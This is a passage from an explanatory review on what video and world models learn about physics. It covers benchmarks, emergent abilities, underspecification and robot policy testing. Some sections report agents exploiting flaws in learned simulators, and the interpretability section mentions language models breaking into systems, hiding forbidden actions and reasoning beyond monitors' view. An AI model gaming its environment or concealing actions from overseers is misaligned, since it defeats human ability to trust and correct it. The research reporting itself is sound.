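A more general objection is that fine-tuning changes a network's weights, and a network might represent something like gravity that 100 examples are too few to bring out. This would matter to someone studying the network's internal workings, but less to a user who hopes the network will apply what it has learned to a new problem, which is the ability Vafa and colleagues set out to measure.

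When they fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board, the boards the networks produced were often wrong but still implied the correct set of legal moves. The networks seem to group together boards that allow the same next moves, which is all that their original training required. This is compatible with the earlier experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves, because a network can use information about the board to choose legal moves without relying on the whole board when it learns something new.

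### Changing the network to get a different law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the format of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network starts with random numbers for each token, so nothing indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. After training, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token's numbers with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this roughly will struggle to calculate distances, and even more to calculate forces.

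More data helped with this, but using fewer bins helped more. In small experiments with a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall in R² followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. By this formula, halving the number of bins helps as much as multiplying the data by 2.2. At the scale of the original study, the benefit of more data slowed markedly.

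They then supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors. What it learned depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well.

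Liu and colleagues describe the second network as Newtonian. But when a network receives only two positions, it has little choice. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the transformer only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. The two-position limit largely determines this result, much as the center-surround target determined the spacing of the grid cells. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to compute gravity in a simplified solar system with one planet and a sun of fixed strength. It is weaker evidence that a transformer would learn to do this if another method were available.

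The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points. Training that rewards accurate prediction may therefore favor Kepler's solution. Liu and colleagues' evidence for both solutions comes from linear probes, so it is unclear whether the Newtonian network would pass Vafa and colleagues' test on new tasks.

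### Balls that change shape

Video generators have a harder task because they must infer positions and speeds from pixels. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained video models from scratch on a simple two-dimensional world. One set of videos shows a ball moving at constant speed, and others show two balls colliding or a ball falling in a curve. The model receives the first three frames, from which it can infer the speed, and generates the rest.

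For a ball in constant motion, the largest model in the main comparison had a velocity error of 0.012 on new videos with sizes and speeds within the training range. This was close to the 0.010 error that came from measuring the speed in a correct video. When the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the error was 0.427. Neither increasing the training data from 30,000 to 3 million videos nor using a larger model reliably reduced this error.

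The models did better with familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations. Kang and colleagues used a simulator with eight types of object, including jars, bars and balls, and put four types in each video, which allows 70 combinations. They held back ten for testing and had people judge whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
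|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so this experiment can't fully separate their effects. But the model trained on the fewest videos already did well on familiar combinations, which suggests that the variety of combinations mattered more than the number of videos. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced abnormal videos 24% of the time, so model size helped as well.

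To test how the models handle unfamiliar speeds, the team trained a model only on slow balls, with speeds from 1.0 to 1.25, and fast ones, from 3.75 to 4.0. When the first frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down toward one of the familiar ranges. With a narrower gap between the training ranges, the ball mostly continued at the right speed. In collisions, the model also did well on new speeds between those in training, but it did badly on speeds beyond them.

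The most striking evidence of copying comes from a test of shape and color. Researchers trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it frames showing a blue ball. The ball turned into a square immediately after those frames. Red squares likewise became balls, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 tests. In similar comparisons, color took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

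In the model's training data, every blue object was square and every object kept its shape. Both rules fitted the data perfectly, and the model followed the one about color. Kang and colleagues call this behavior "case-based", meaning that the model imitates the most similar training example.

In another, less clear example from Kang and colleagues, slow balls sometimes reversed course when the training data included fast balls moving in both directions. They suggest that the model matched the slow ball to a training video of a ball going the other way. But a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left. If they are right, the model must have measured similarity in some other way.

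D3M's results fit this pattern. The unfamiliar universes it was tested on were closer to new combinations of familiar physics than to new physics. Its successor failed on transverse waves, which were entirely new to it.

### Filmed experiments

Tests in a world of colored balls may be a poor guide to models trained on millions of real videos. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on film of 66 real experiments. In one, dominoes fall toward a rubber duck placed partway along the row. The model receives a single frame or up to three seconds of film, usually with a text description, and must generate the next five seconds.

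The Physics-IQ benchmark compares generated videos with real ones by where, when and how much the picture changes, and by how much their pixels differ. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, because real dominoes don't fall exactly the same way each time. A score of 100 means that a generated video matches the first recording as well as the second recording does.

The best of the eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora scored 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When the team asked another AI model to pick out the generated video from a pair, it identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a video from Runway Gen 3, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, and a candle appears and catches fire.

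Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across eight models, though a test with so few models could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Sora's results still show that a realistic video can be physically wrong.

However, Sora's low score overstates how poorly it models physics. Sora often cut to another camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the benchmark penalizes this heavily. The benchmark also penalizes a video in which the dominoes fall plausibly but differently from the real footage.

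Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found further problems with the benchmark. About 35% of the text descriptions were unclear, and some were wrong. Around 30% of the reference videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The revised benchmark corrects these problems and gives every video equal weight. It changed the ranking of the six newer models they tested, the best of which scored 34.8.

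Sora 2's scores show that factors other than knowledge of physics can greatly affect the result. With the original descriptions, it scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 and averaged 15.7 in April 2026. Better descriptions raised the April score to 26.5, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. The model is unlikely to have lost most of its knowledge of physics in six months, so a change in how the product handles the camera or the instructions seems more likely. A single Physics-IQ score is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned about physics, although the large gap between all the models and real film is hard to attribute to such factors alone.

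### Surprise at impossible events

A model might have learned more about physics than the videos it generates show. Psychologists face a similar problem with babies, who can't explain what they expect, so they measure how long babies look at impossible events. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applies the same idea to V-JEPA, one of the video encoders that Huang and colleagues probed.

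V-JEPA trains by predicting a learned summary of the hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels. Researchers measure its "surprise" as the distance between its prediction and the summary of what actually happens. They test it on two similar videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video.

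V-JEPA distinguished possible from impossible events in both synthetic and real videos, without training on the test. The paper concludes that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. "Emerges" in its title means that nobody programmed or directly trained the ability, not that it was a surprise. The result is evidence that video models learn more than how things look. But V-JEPA wasn't accurate under all conditions, and its task was easier than Physics-IQ's. It only had to rate one video as less expected than another, whereas a generator has to get every detail of the outcome right.

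*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) examined what V-JEPA 2, the newer version, retains about an object after it disappears from view. The study tested whether the part of the network that makes predictions still indicated that the object was there, in a format where guessing would score 0.5. In one version of the network, the probability of "present" was 0.92 one step after the object disappeared and 0.00 at the next step, about a quarter of a second later.

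The encoder's activations still contained information about the contents of a closed box 3.5 seconds after the box hid them, but the predictor did not carry this information forward. This is another case of a later stage failing to use information that is present in the network. A network can therefore show the right kind of surprise in a test and still have a poor memory for hidden objects.

### Returning to the same place

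Interactive video models have to remember whole streets and rooms, but until recently benchmarks hardly tested this. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), which introduces one such model, points out that earlier benchmarks measured picture quality and camera control but did not require the user to return to a place. At least six benchmarks published between April and November 2026 now require this.

Comparing the first and last pictures is an unreliable way to measure such a return, because the pictures will also be similar if the model barely moves the camera. DreamX-World therefore subtracts the similarity that slow movement alone would produce, and *R2M-Bench* (2026) likewise compares each return with how similar the model's pictures ordinarily are over time. *WorldMark* (2026) excludes frozen videos from its memory scores.

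*StrideWorld* (2026) notes that models also differ in how far they move the camera in response to the same command. A user who turns right and then left for equal times may not end up facing the original direction. If the pictures from before and after the turns differ, the model may have failed to retain the house's appearance or may just be showing it from another angle. WorldMark addresses this by matching pictures from the outward and return journeys by how much the view has shifted, not how much time has passed.

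*WorldRoamBench* (2026) reconstructs the shape of the scene before and after the return, rather than comparing individual pictures. It then scores how much of the original structure is still there, which falls if the model drops a wall, and how much of the later structure was there before, which falls if the model adds one.

Some benchmarks test a generated video by reconstructing a 3D scene from it and checking the video against that scene. Reconstruction software that is good at finding a consistent scene may hide the inconsistencies it is supposed to detect. WorldMark gives this as a reason for using a network that estimates the geometry in a single pass.

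According to WorldMark, models now score close to the maximum for consistency between neighboring frames, but not for geometry over longer periods. Neighboring frames share most of their content, so a model can keep them consistent using little more than the previous frame.

The models also have trouble with objects that go out of view. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten leading models on scenes in which an object disappears and comes back, sometimes after changing while out of sight. None reliably kept track of the object, and Google DeepMind acknowledges the same weakness in Genie 4. Such errors may not bother a casual player, but an agent that trains in a generated world can learn to exploit them.

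How strongly a good score supports the claim that a model has learned a scene's three-dimensional structure depends on the camera's route. *iWorld-Bench* (2026) tests 14 models by moving the camera out and back, then comparing frames at equal distances from the midpoint. A model could pass this test by replaying its stored frames in reverse, without representing the scene in three dimensions.

*SceneMemBench* (2026) includes a test that makes replaying earlier frames much less useful. The camera moves forward along a path from A to B, then turns around and looks back toward A. The model has never generated this view, so it has no frame to replay. It has to show the same path from the opposite direction, with left and right exchanged and new objects in the foreground. A high score would be better evidence of a three-dimensional model, but not proof, because the test covers only one straight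 path.

R2M-Bench also states a limit of its own scores, which is that matching details after a return to the same place support the idea of a persistent scene but do not establish that the whole scene is consistent.

### Would more data fix it?

Many researchers, including Motamed and colleagues, expect these failures to disappear as models grow. Motamed and colleagues argue that understanding physics better should help a model predict video, so training on more video should eventually produce that understanding. Kang and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because their models had at most 456 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

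Newer models score higher on Physics-IQ. Under the original rules and descriptions, the best model given a single picture scored 22.8 in early 2025. In Rädsch and colleagues' tests, Wan 2.2 scored 35.4 under the same rules, and Sora 2 scored 42.8 in the October 2025 run. The highest score they report is 62.6, from a method that uses a separate learned world model to guide a video generator. This is fast progress for a benchmark less than two years old, although steadier cameras may explain some of it.

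Size alone doesn't explain the differences between the newer models, however.

| Model | Weights | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | Undisclosed | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 8.3 billion | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14 billion | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 16 billion | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | Undisclosed | 26.5 |
| P-Video | Undisclosed | 25.3 |

Among the three models with known sizes, the smallest did best and the largest did worst. Their training data and methods also differ, so this shows only that other choices can outweigh size, not that increasing size hurts performance.

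The second taxi dataset, with altered street lengths, had 14 times as many tokens as the first, and the network trained on it was about 17 times as large. That network did no better on the same-state test and slightly worse with detours. A network of the same size trained on random routes did far better, with less than three times as many tokens as the second dataset. Random routes take a taxi through the same corner in many different ways, including some that no sensible driver would choose. Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on artificial games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed.

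The kind of data these networks train on matters at least as much as the amount. To teach object permanence, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, designed 150 programs that generate scenes about hidden and solid objects, and used them to make 1.5 million training examples and a 300-question exam. A video model that they fine-tuned on these examples scored the best of its type on the exam. Since the training examples and the exam come from the same family of programs, the result may show skill with this type of scene more than a general grasp of permanence.

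Two other findings suggest that variety is only a partial remedy. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models generally do worse when a scene involves several physical laws in turn, as when an object falls and then strikes another. To predict the collision, a model has to carry over the object's position and speed from the end of the fall, which current models do poorly. Kang and colleagues' models could chain two familiar events together, but in a far simpler world. The models tested in *Apple-π* also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

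Kang and colleagues raise a different limit: an image may not contain enough information to predict what will happen. If a ball and a gap differ in width by one pixel, a model can't reliably tell from the video whether the ball will pass through. More video will not settle such cases, although a robot that could push the ball might. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, raises the same doubt in its title.

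## Predicting and verifying what a network has learned

When Ho said that nobody knew how D3M handled unfamiliar universes, she was describing the state of physicists' theories in 2019. Designers are surprised when a network does something they didn't expect, but their expectations can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the network. Such surprises are common because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

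### What a surprise is evidence of

Sometimes a network's ability surprises people mostly because earlier testing was incomplete. One design of the GQN could draw rooms with seven objects as soon as its training ended, but Eslami and colleagues could find this out only by testing it on such rooms. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about networks that generate text. People can ask these networks to do tasks that were not an explicit part of their training, and probably nobody knows the full range of what they can do.

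A capability can also come from the input, as much of D3M's did from the Zel'dovich approximation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a similar objection about language models from Lu and others, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to worked examples in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. To check for this, researchers can remove the helpful part of the input, or give the same input to a much simpler method and see how well it does.

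Researchers learn more when a surprise contradicts a definite theory. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training goal might be the cause, and proposed a design that reads text in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM, which kept the one-directional design but had 540 billion weights, later did better than guessing, so the design had not been the obstacle. Ho had no comparable theory for D3M to contradict, so her surprise was harder to learn from.

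Finally, a capability may look sudden only because of how researchers measured it. This possibility has caused a long argument.

### The dispute over sudden capabilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, regardless of whether anyone built it in or wanted it. In one of their examples, arithmetic with numbers of up to three digits, GPT-3's smaller versions got almost none of the problems right, while the version with 13 billion weights did clearly better. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion weights to show a similar improvement. Someone who extrapolated only from the smaller versions would have predicted that larger ones would also fail.

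In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the scoring. (Schaeffer also led the critique of the grid-cell results.) Suppose an answer has L digits and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability

accuracy ≈ p^L.

Suppose a network gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the share of answers that are entirely correct from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong digits falls gradually, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

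More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, appeared under two measures that give no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small versions got more answers exactly right than they would by chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect.

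"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that deliberately made an ability seem to appear abruptly. As small autoencoders trained on photographs increased in size, their average reconstruction error fell smoothly. Counting only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff made the same improvement look sudden. Judging view synthesis by whether a picture is "good enough" could produce the same effect.

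Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that small models gradually assigned more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this did not predict the model size at which scores would rise, and that jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose one answer, so small errors can't multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

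Later work found jumps that remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted models' exam results against their training error rather than their size. Performance began to rise at a certain level of training error, even when the researchers scored the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

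*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful explanation so far. Most studies train one network of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then tested the networks on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

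To see why this produces jumps, suppose that successful networks score 90% and failed ones 5%. If a slightly larger size raises the share of successes from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains only one network of each size may see that jump.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method had not created them. No network succeeded below a certain size, but that size was well below the one at which most networks succeeded. The team also took an existing language model with half a billion weights and made 80 versions of it, each time randomizing part of the final layers and retraining the model. These versions formed similar groups. This is weaker evidence about large models because the versions shared nearly all of their original training,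 and the groups differed largely in whether they had learned to answer in a multiple-choice format.

The scoring therefore explains many of the published jumps, but not all. Zhao and colleagues' result also suggests a limit on prediction, because even a perfect forecast of the average would not show which group the next network will fall into. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests trusting a claim of emergence more if it still holds after changes to the measure, the prompt and the selection of test cases, and if an internal mechanism supports it.

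### A flawless minute

People who walk through a generated world also tend to give no partial credit. If a door vanishes once, they notice. A minute of video at 24 frames per second, Genie 3's speed, contains 1,440 frames. If each frame has a probability ε of containing a visible mistake, and the mistakes are independent, then

chance of a flawless minute = (1 − ε)^1440.

| Chance of a mistake in each frame | Average mistakes per minute | Chance of a flawless minute |
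|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.4 | About 1 in 2 million |
| 0.1% | 1.44 | 24% |
| 0.01% | 0.144 | 87% |
| 0.001% | 0.0144 | 99% |

The improvement shown down this table would look steady to designers who track mistakes per frame, but a user who wants a full minute without mistakes would see the same improvement as no successes at first, then an occasional one, then a system that usually works.

The independence assumption is wrong for video models, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is also wrong for text. Each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next, so a door missing from one frame will probably be missing from the following ones too. Because faulty frames cluster in this way, flawless minutes can be more common than the table suggests. Suppose 0.1% of frames are faulty but each mistake lasts 72 frames, or three seconds. A minute then contains an average of 1.44 faulty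 frames but only 0.02 separate mistakes, so about 98% of minutes are flawless.

One can avoid the assumption by letting εₜ be the chance that frame t contains the first mistake, given that every earlier frame was correct. The chance of a flawless minute is then exactly

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)⋯(1 − ε₁₄₄₀),

however the mistakes depend on one another. But εₜ may grow as the model moves further from its starting picture. If it rises steadily from 0.01% to 0.1% over the minute, 45% of minutes are flawless, whereas a tester who measured only the first second would have predicted about 87%. Google DeepMind's statement that Genie 4's drift is more noticeable in longer simulations suggests that something like this happens.

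The risk also depends on how much the user moves, because someone who walks around the building gives the model many more chances to forget a door than someone who stands still. A per-frame error rate therefore means little without a description of the user's route.

### Equal scores, different networks

The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and doesn't favor any of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training has a similar problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Only some of these networks may work in new conditions, and the procedure doesn't favor the ones that will. Which network it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

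D'Amour and colleagues tested this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. They retrained networks with changes, such as a new random seed, that left the ordinary test score about the same. They then gave the networks "stress tests", each designed to check one kind of behavior, and the results differed between networks.

Those differences distinguish underspecification from another common failure, in which a network scores best on the training data by using the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict cancer in the training data, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse, and training with another seed would not have helped. With underspecification, a network that uses a better rule can score just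 as well, and a designer may get one by luck.

For example, Zhao and colleagues' addition networks differed in whether they could handle longer numbers, even when they had the same training data and settings. Some very shallow networks had perfect accuracy on the lengths they were trained on but never succeeded on longer ones.

The blue ball that turned into a square in Kang and colleagues' study is a less typical case. The data left open whether color or shape mattered, but the model relied on color every time, so the training procedure evidently produced a strong bias toward it. Comparing several trained networks is therefore useful but limited. At least one must be wrong if they make incompatible predictions about a fully visible scene, but they may all share the same bad bias even if they agree.

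D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test, all of which suit spatial models. Researchers can score parts of the test data separately, such as corridors and forests. They can change the test data as a whole, as He and colleagues did when they altered the amount of matter in their simulated universe. Or they can change a single input in a way that should have a known effect, as Wu and colleagues did when they moved LVSM's coordinate system. The last type is especially convenient because researchers know the correct output without taking another photograph.

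### An agent that learned the wrong game

An unverified model becomes riskier when another program learns from it. In *Take Cover*, a scenario based on the video game Doom, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play this game without letting it practice in the game itself.

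Two networks learned from 10,000 recorded games in which the player moved at random. The first learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. The second, a recurrent network, learned to predict a probability distribution for the next picture's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together these networks served as a learned version of the game. The agent's controller, which has only 1,088 weights, was trained entirely inside it.

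In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear, but neither method works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the learned game less predictable by raising the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each predicted step. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent in both games.

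| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random scores 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the trained agent scored nearly perfectly in the learned game but slightly below random play in the real one. At that temperature, the monsters in the learned game never shoot, whatever the agent does, because the model can't switch from predicting "no fireball" to predicting one. The agent therefore had nothing to exploit or learn, so this result isn't a clean measurement of exploitation.

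At a temperature of 1.15, the agent easily passed the 750 steps that count as solving the real game. The extra randomness made the learned game harder than the real one and its errors harder to exploit. But the scores in the learned game would not have led anyone to choose this temperature, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find out which one worked.

"World Models" gives two reasons why the agent could exploit errors in the learned game. The controller received the recurrent network's internal activations, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. The agent also tended to seek out situations unlike those in the recorded games, where the learned game was most likely to be wrong.

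Choosing the strategy that scores best in a learned game favors strategies that the game overrates. Suppose 1,000 strategies would all survive 500 steps in the real game, and the learned game misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 100 steps. The strategy that looks best will appear to survive about 820 steps, and the extra 320 will be entirely error. An agent that searches more strategies will find larger errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the Doom case, says such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

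The problem persists in recent robotics. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to lift a box by its handle. Its policy, the program that chooses its actions, was trained in a learned model. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose because, in the model, this made the box jump into the robot's grasp. The researchers ran the policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the model. This is a good way to repair an error that a policy has already exploited, but a policy trained in the corrected model could learn to exploit another.

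According to *PlayWorld* (2026), even a small mistake about depth or contact can make a failed grasp succeed in the model, so a policy can improve there while getting worse on the robot. It recommends stopping training early based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to its original version. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead uses a second model during policy training to estimate how much of a generated sequence is hallucinated. This may reduce false rewards, but the second model's estimates can also be wrong.

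### Testing robots in generated video

Because tests on real robots are slow and expensive, robot designers also use world models just to test policies. Errors in the world model do less harm here than in training, because the policy doesn't adapt to them. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) start with a picture of the scene and let the policy choose an action. A video model generates what the robot's camera would see next, the policy chooses another action, and the cycle repeats. Another AI model then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. These tests preserved the ranking of different policies, although the video model had trouble generating realistic contact between the robot and objects.

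According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), such a test should accurately predict how the policies rank, how often they succeed, and what risks they pose. The evidence is best for rankings. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies, each in the same 90 sessions, with GPT-5 as the judge. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

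The correlation is high, but it comes from only six policies, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to above 0.99. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right, since a model that overestimated every policy by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1. This model also received the first picture and the sequence of actions from the session, whereas Quevedo and colleagues' video model interacted with the policies. If a robot drops a cup and reaches for it again, the second reach is already in that sequence, so the input reveals part of what happened.

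Predicted success rates tend to be too high. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predictions with the results of a conventional simulator across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. For the existing models, the best-fitting line was

predicted rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087.

By this formula, a policy that always fails appears to succeed almost 9% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 91% of the time. The bias mostly favors bad policies because the models show tasks being completed after failed grasps. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, though it had only five real trials for each task and policy.

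Even the ranking of policies can depend on minor settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three robot policies in five world models that generate video by removing noise in steps. With only two steps, the models trained only for accurate reconstruction ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order, so a designer who used fewer steps to save time could have chosen the worse policy. The models also trained to make their internal representations predictable over time kept the right order.

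Risk is the hardest of the three to predict. *WorldFailBench* (2026) examined whether seven world models reproduce how policies fail and which changes in a scene turn success into failure, and found substantial gaps in both. A policy that succeeds in a tidy kitchen may fail when someone moves the kettle, and a world model that misses this failure will make the policy look ready to use.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that good agreement in the past may not carry over to a new policy, which might reach unfamiliar states or exploit a flaw in the model. Policies trained inside the world model are the most likely to do this. Testing them in the same model would be nearly circular, so their designers need to test them on a real robot, or at least in a different model.

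### What each check can certify

An ordinary test on held-out data estimates average performance on data of the same kind, with limited precision. If a video model produces n flawless minutes in a row, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than about 3/n of minutes. After 100 flawless minutes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 flawless minutes, and the test routes would have to resemble those that users will take.

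Stress tests can extend a claim about what a network has learned, but only to the changes tested. Problems with exact solutions, such as the spheres and waves that Jamieson and colleagues used, remove doubt about the right answer but cover few situations. Probes can show that information is readable from the network, and interventions can show that the output depends on it, but only in scenes like those tested. None of these checks establishes what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried.

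A formal guarantee would cover such inputs, because it is a proof about every input in a defined set. It requires exact definitions of the set and the property to prove, and a way to bound the network's behavior across the whole set. For example, if one step of a network computes y = 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, then y is at least 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. A program can compute such limits layer by layer to prove that the final output stays within a certain range.

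The limits tend to become too loose to be useful in a deep network. For example, suppose a later layer subtracts one activation from another that always equals it. The difference is always zero, but a program that tracks only the range of each activation, 0.4 to 0.6, calculates that the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. More careful methods also track how activations are related, but they require much more computation.

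For spatial models, stating a property precisely may be harder than verifying it. It is easy to be precise about a property like "small changes in brightness don't alter the predicted depth by more than 10 cm". "The house is still there when the user comes back" is harder, because someone has to define which of all possible pictures show that house from that position. The natural way to do so is with a 3D model of the house, which a system like Genie 3 does not use.

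A guarantee about a learned model also doesn't extend to the world the model imitates. Someone might have correctly proved that Ha and Schmidhuber's agent almost always survives in the learned game at a temperature of 0.10, but the proof would not have applied to the real game. A proof used to certify a robot would need assumptions about friction, lighting and people's behavior, which only measurements can check.

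Designers can build some narrower guarantees into a system without knowing what its network has learned. The order of the GQN's input pictures can't affect its result, apart from rounding errors, and a house stored as 3D Gaussians can't move when the user looks away. A mechanical speed limiter limits a robot's speed whatever commands the network sends to the motors.

### Explaining the mechanism

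A complete account of how a network works could in principle do better than testing, because researchers could use it to derive the network's behavior in situations they had never tried. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued this goal for years by trying to break networks into understandable components and describe how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that such an account has proven difficult. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

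Some language models have broken into real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to that behavior. Developers have also relied on reading models' written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than Anthropic's earlier models. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable than fully explaining it, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

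Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Other researchers think this change is premature. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is really happening in a network, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of parts of networks.

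In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons in large models are already understandable. One well-known neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as evidence that networks use the same neuron to represent unrelated ideas. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood.

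Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what activates each neuron is different from knowing what millions of them will do together in an unfamiliar scene. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. But an incomplete explanation can still be useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. Jamieson and colleagues explained D3M's successor without describing its neurons, yet they had good reason to expect from their explanation that the network would fail on transverse waves, and it did.
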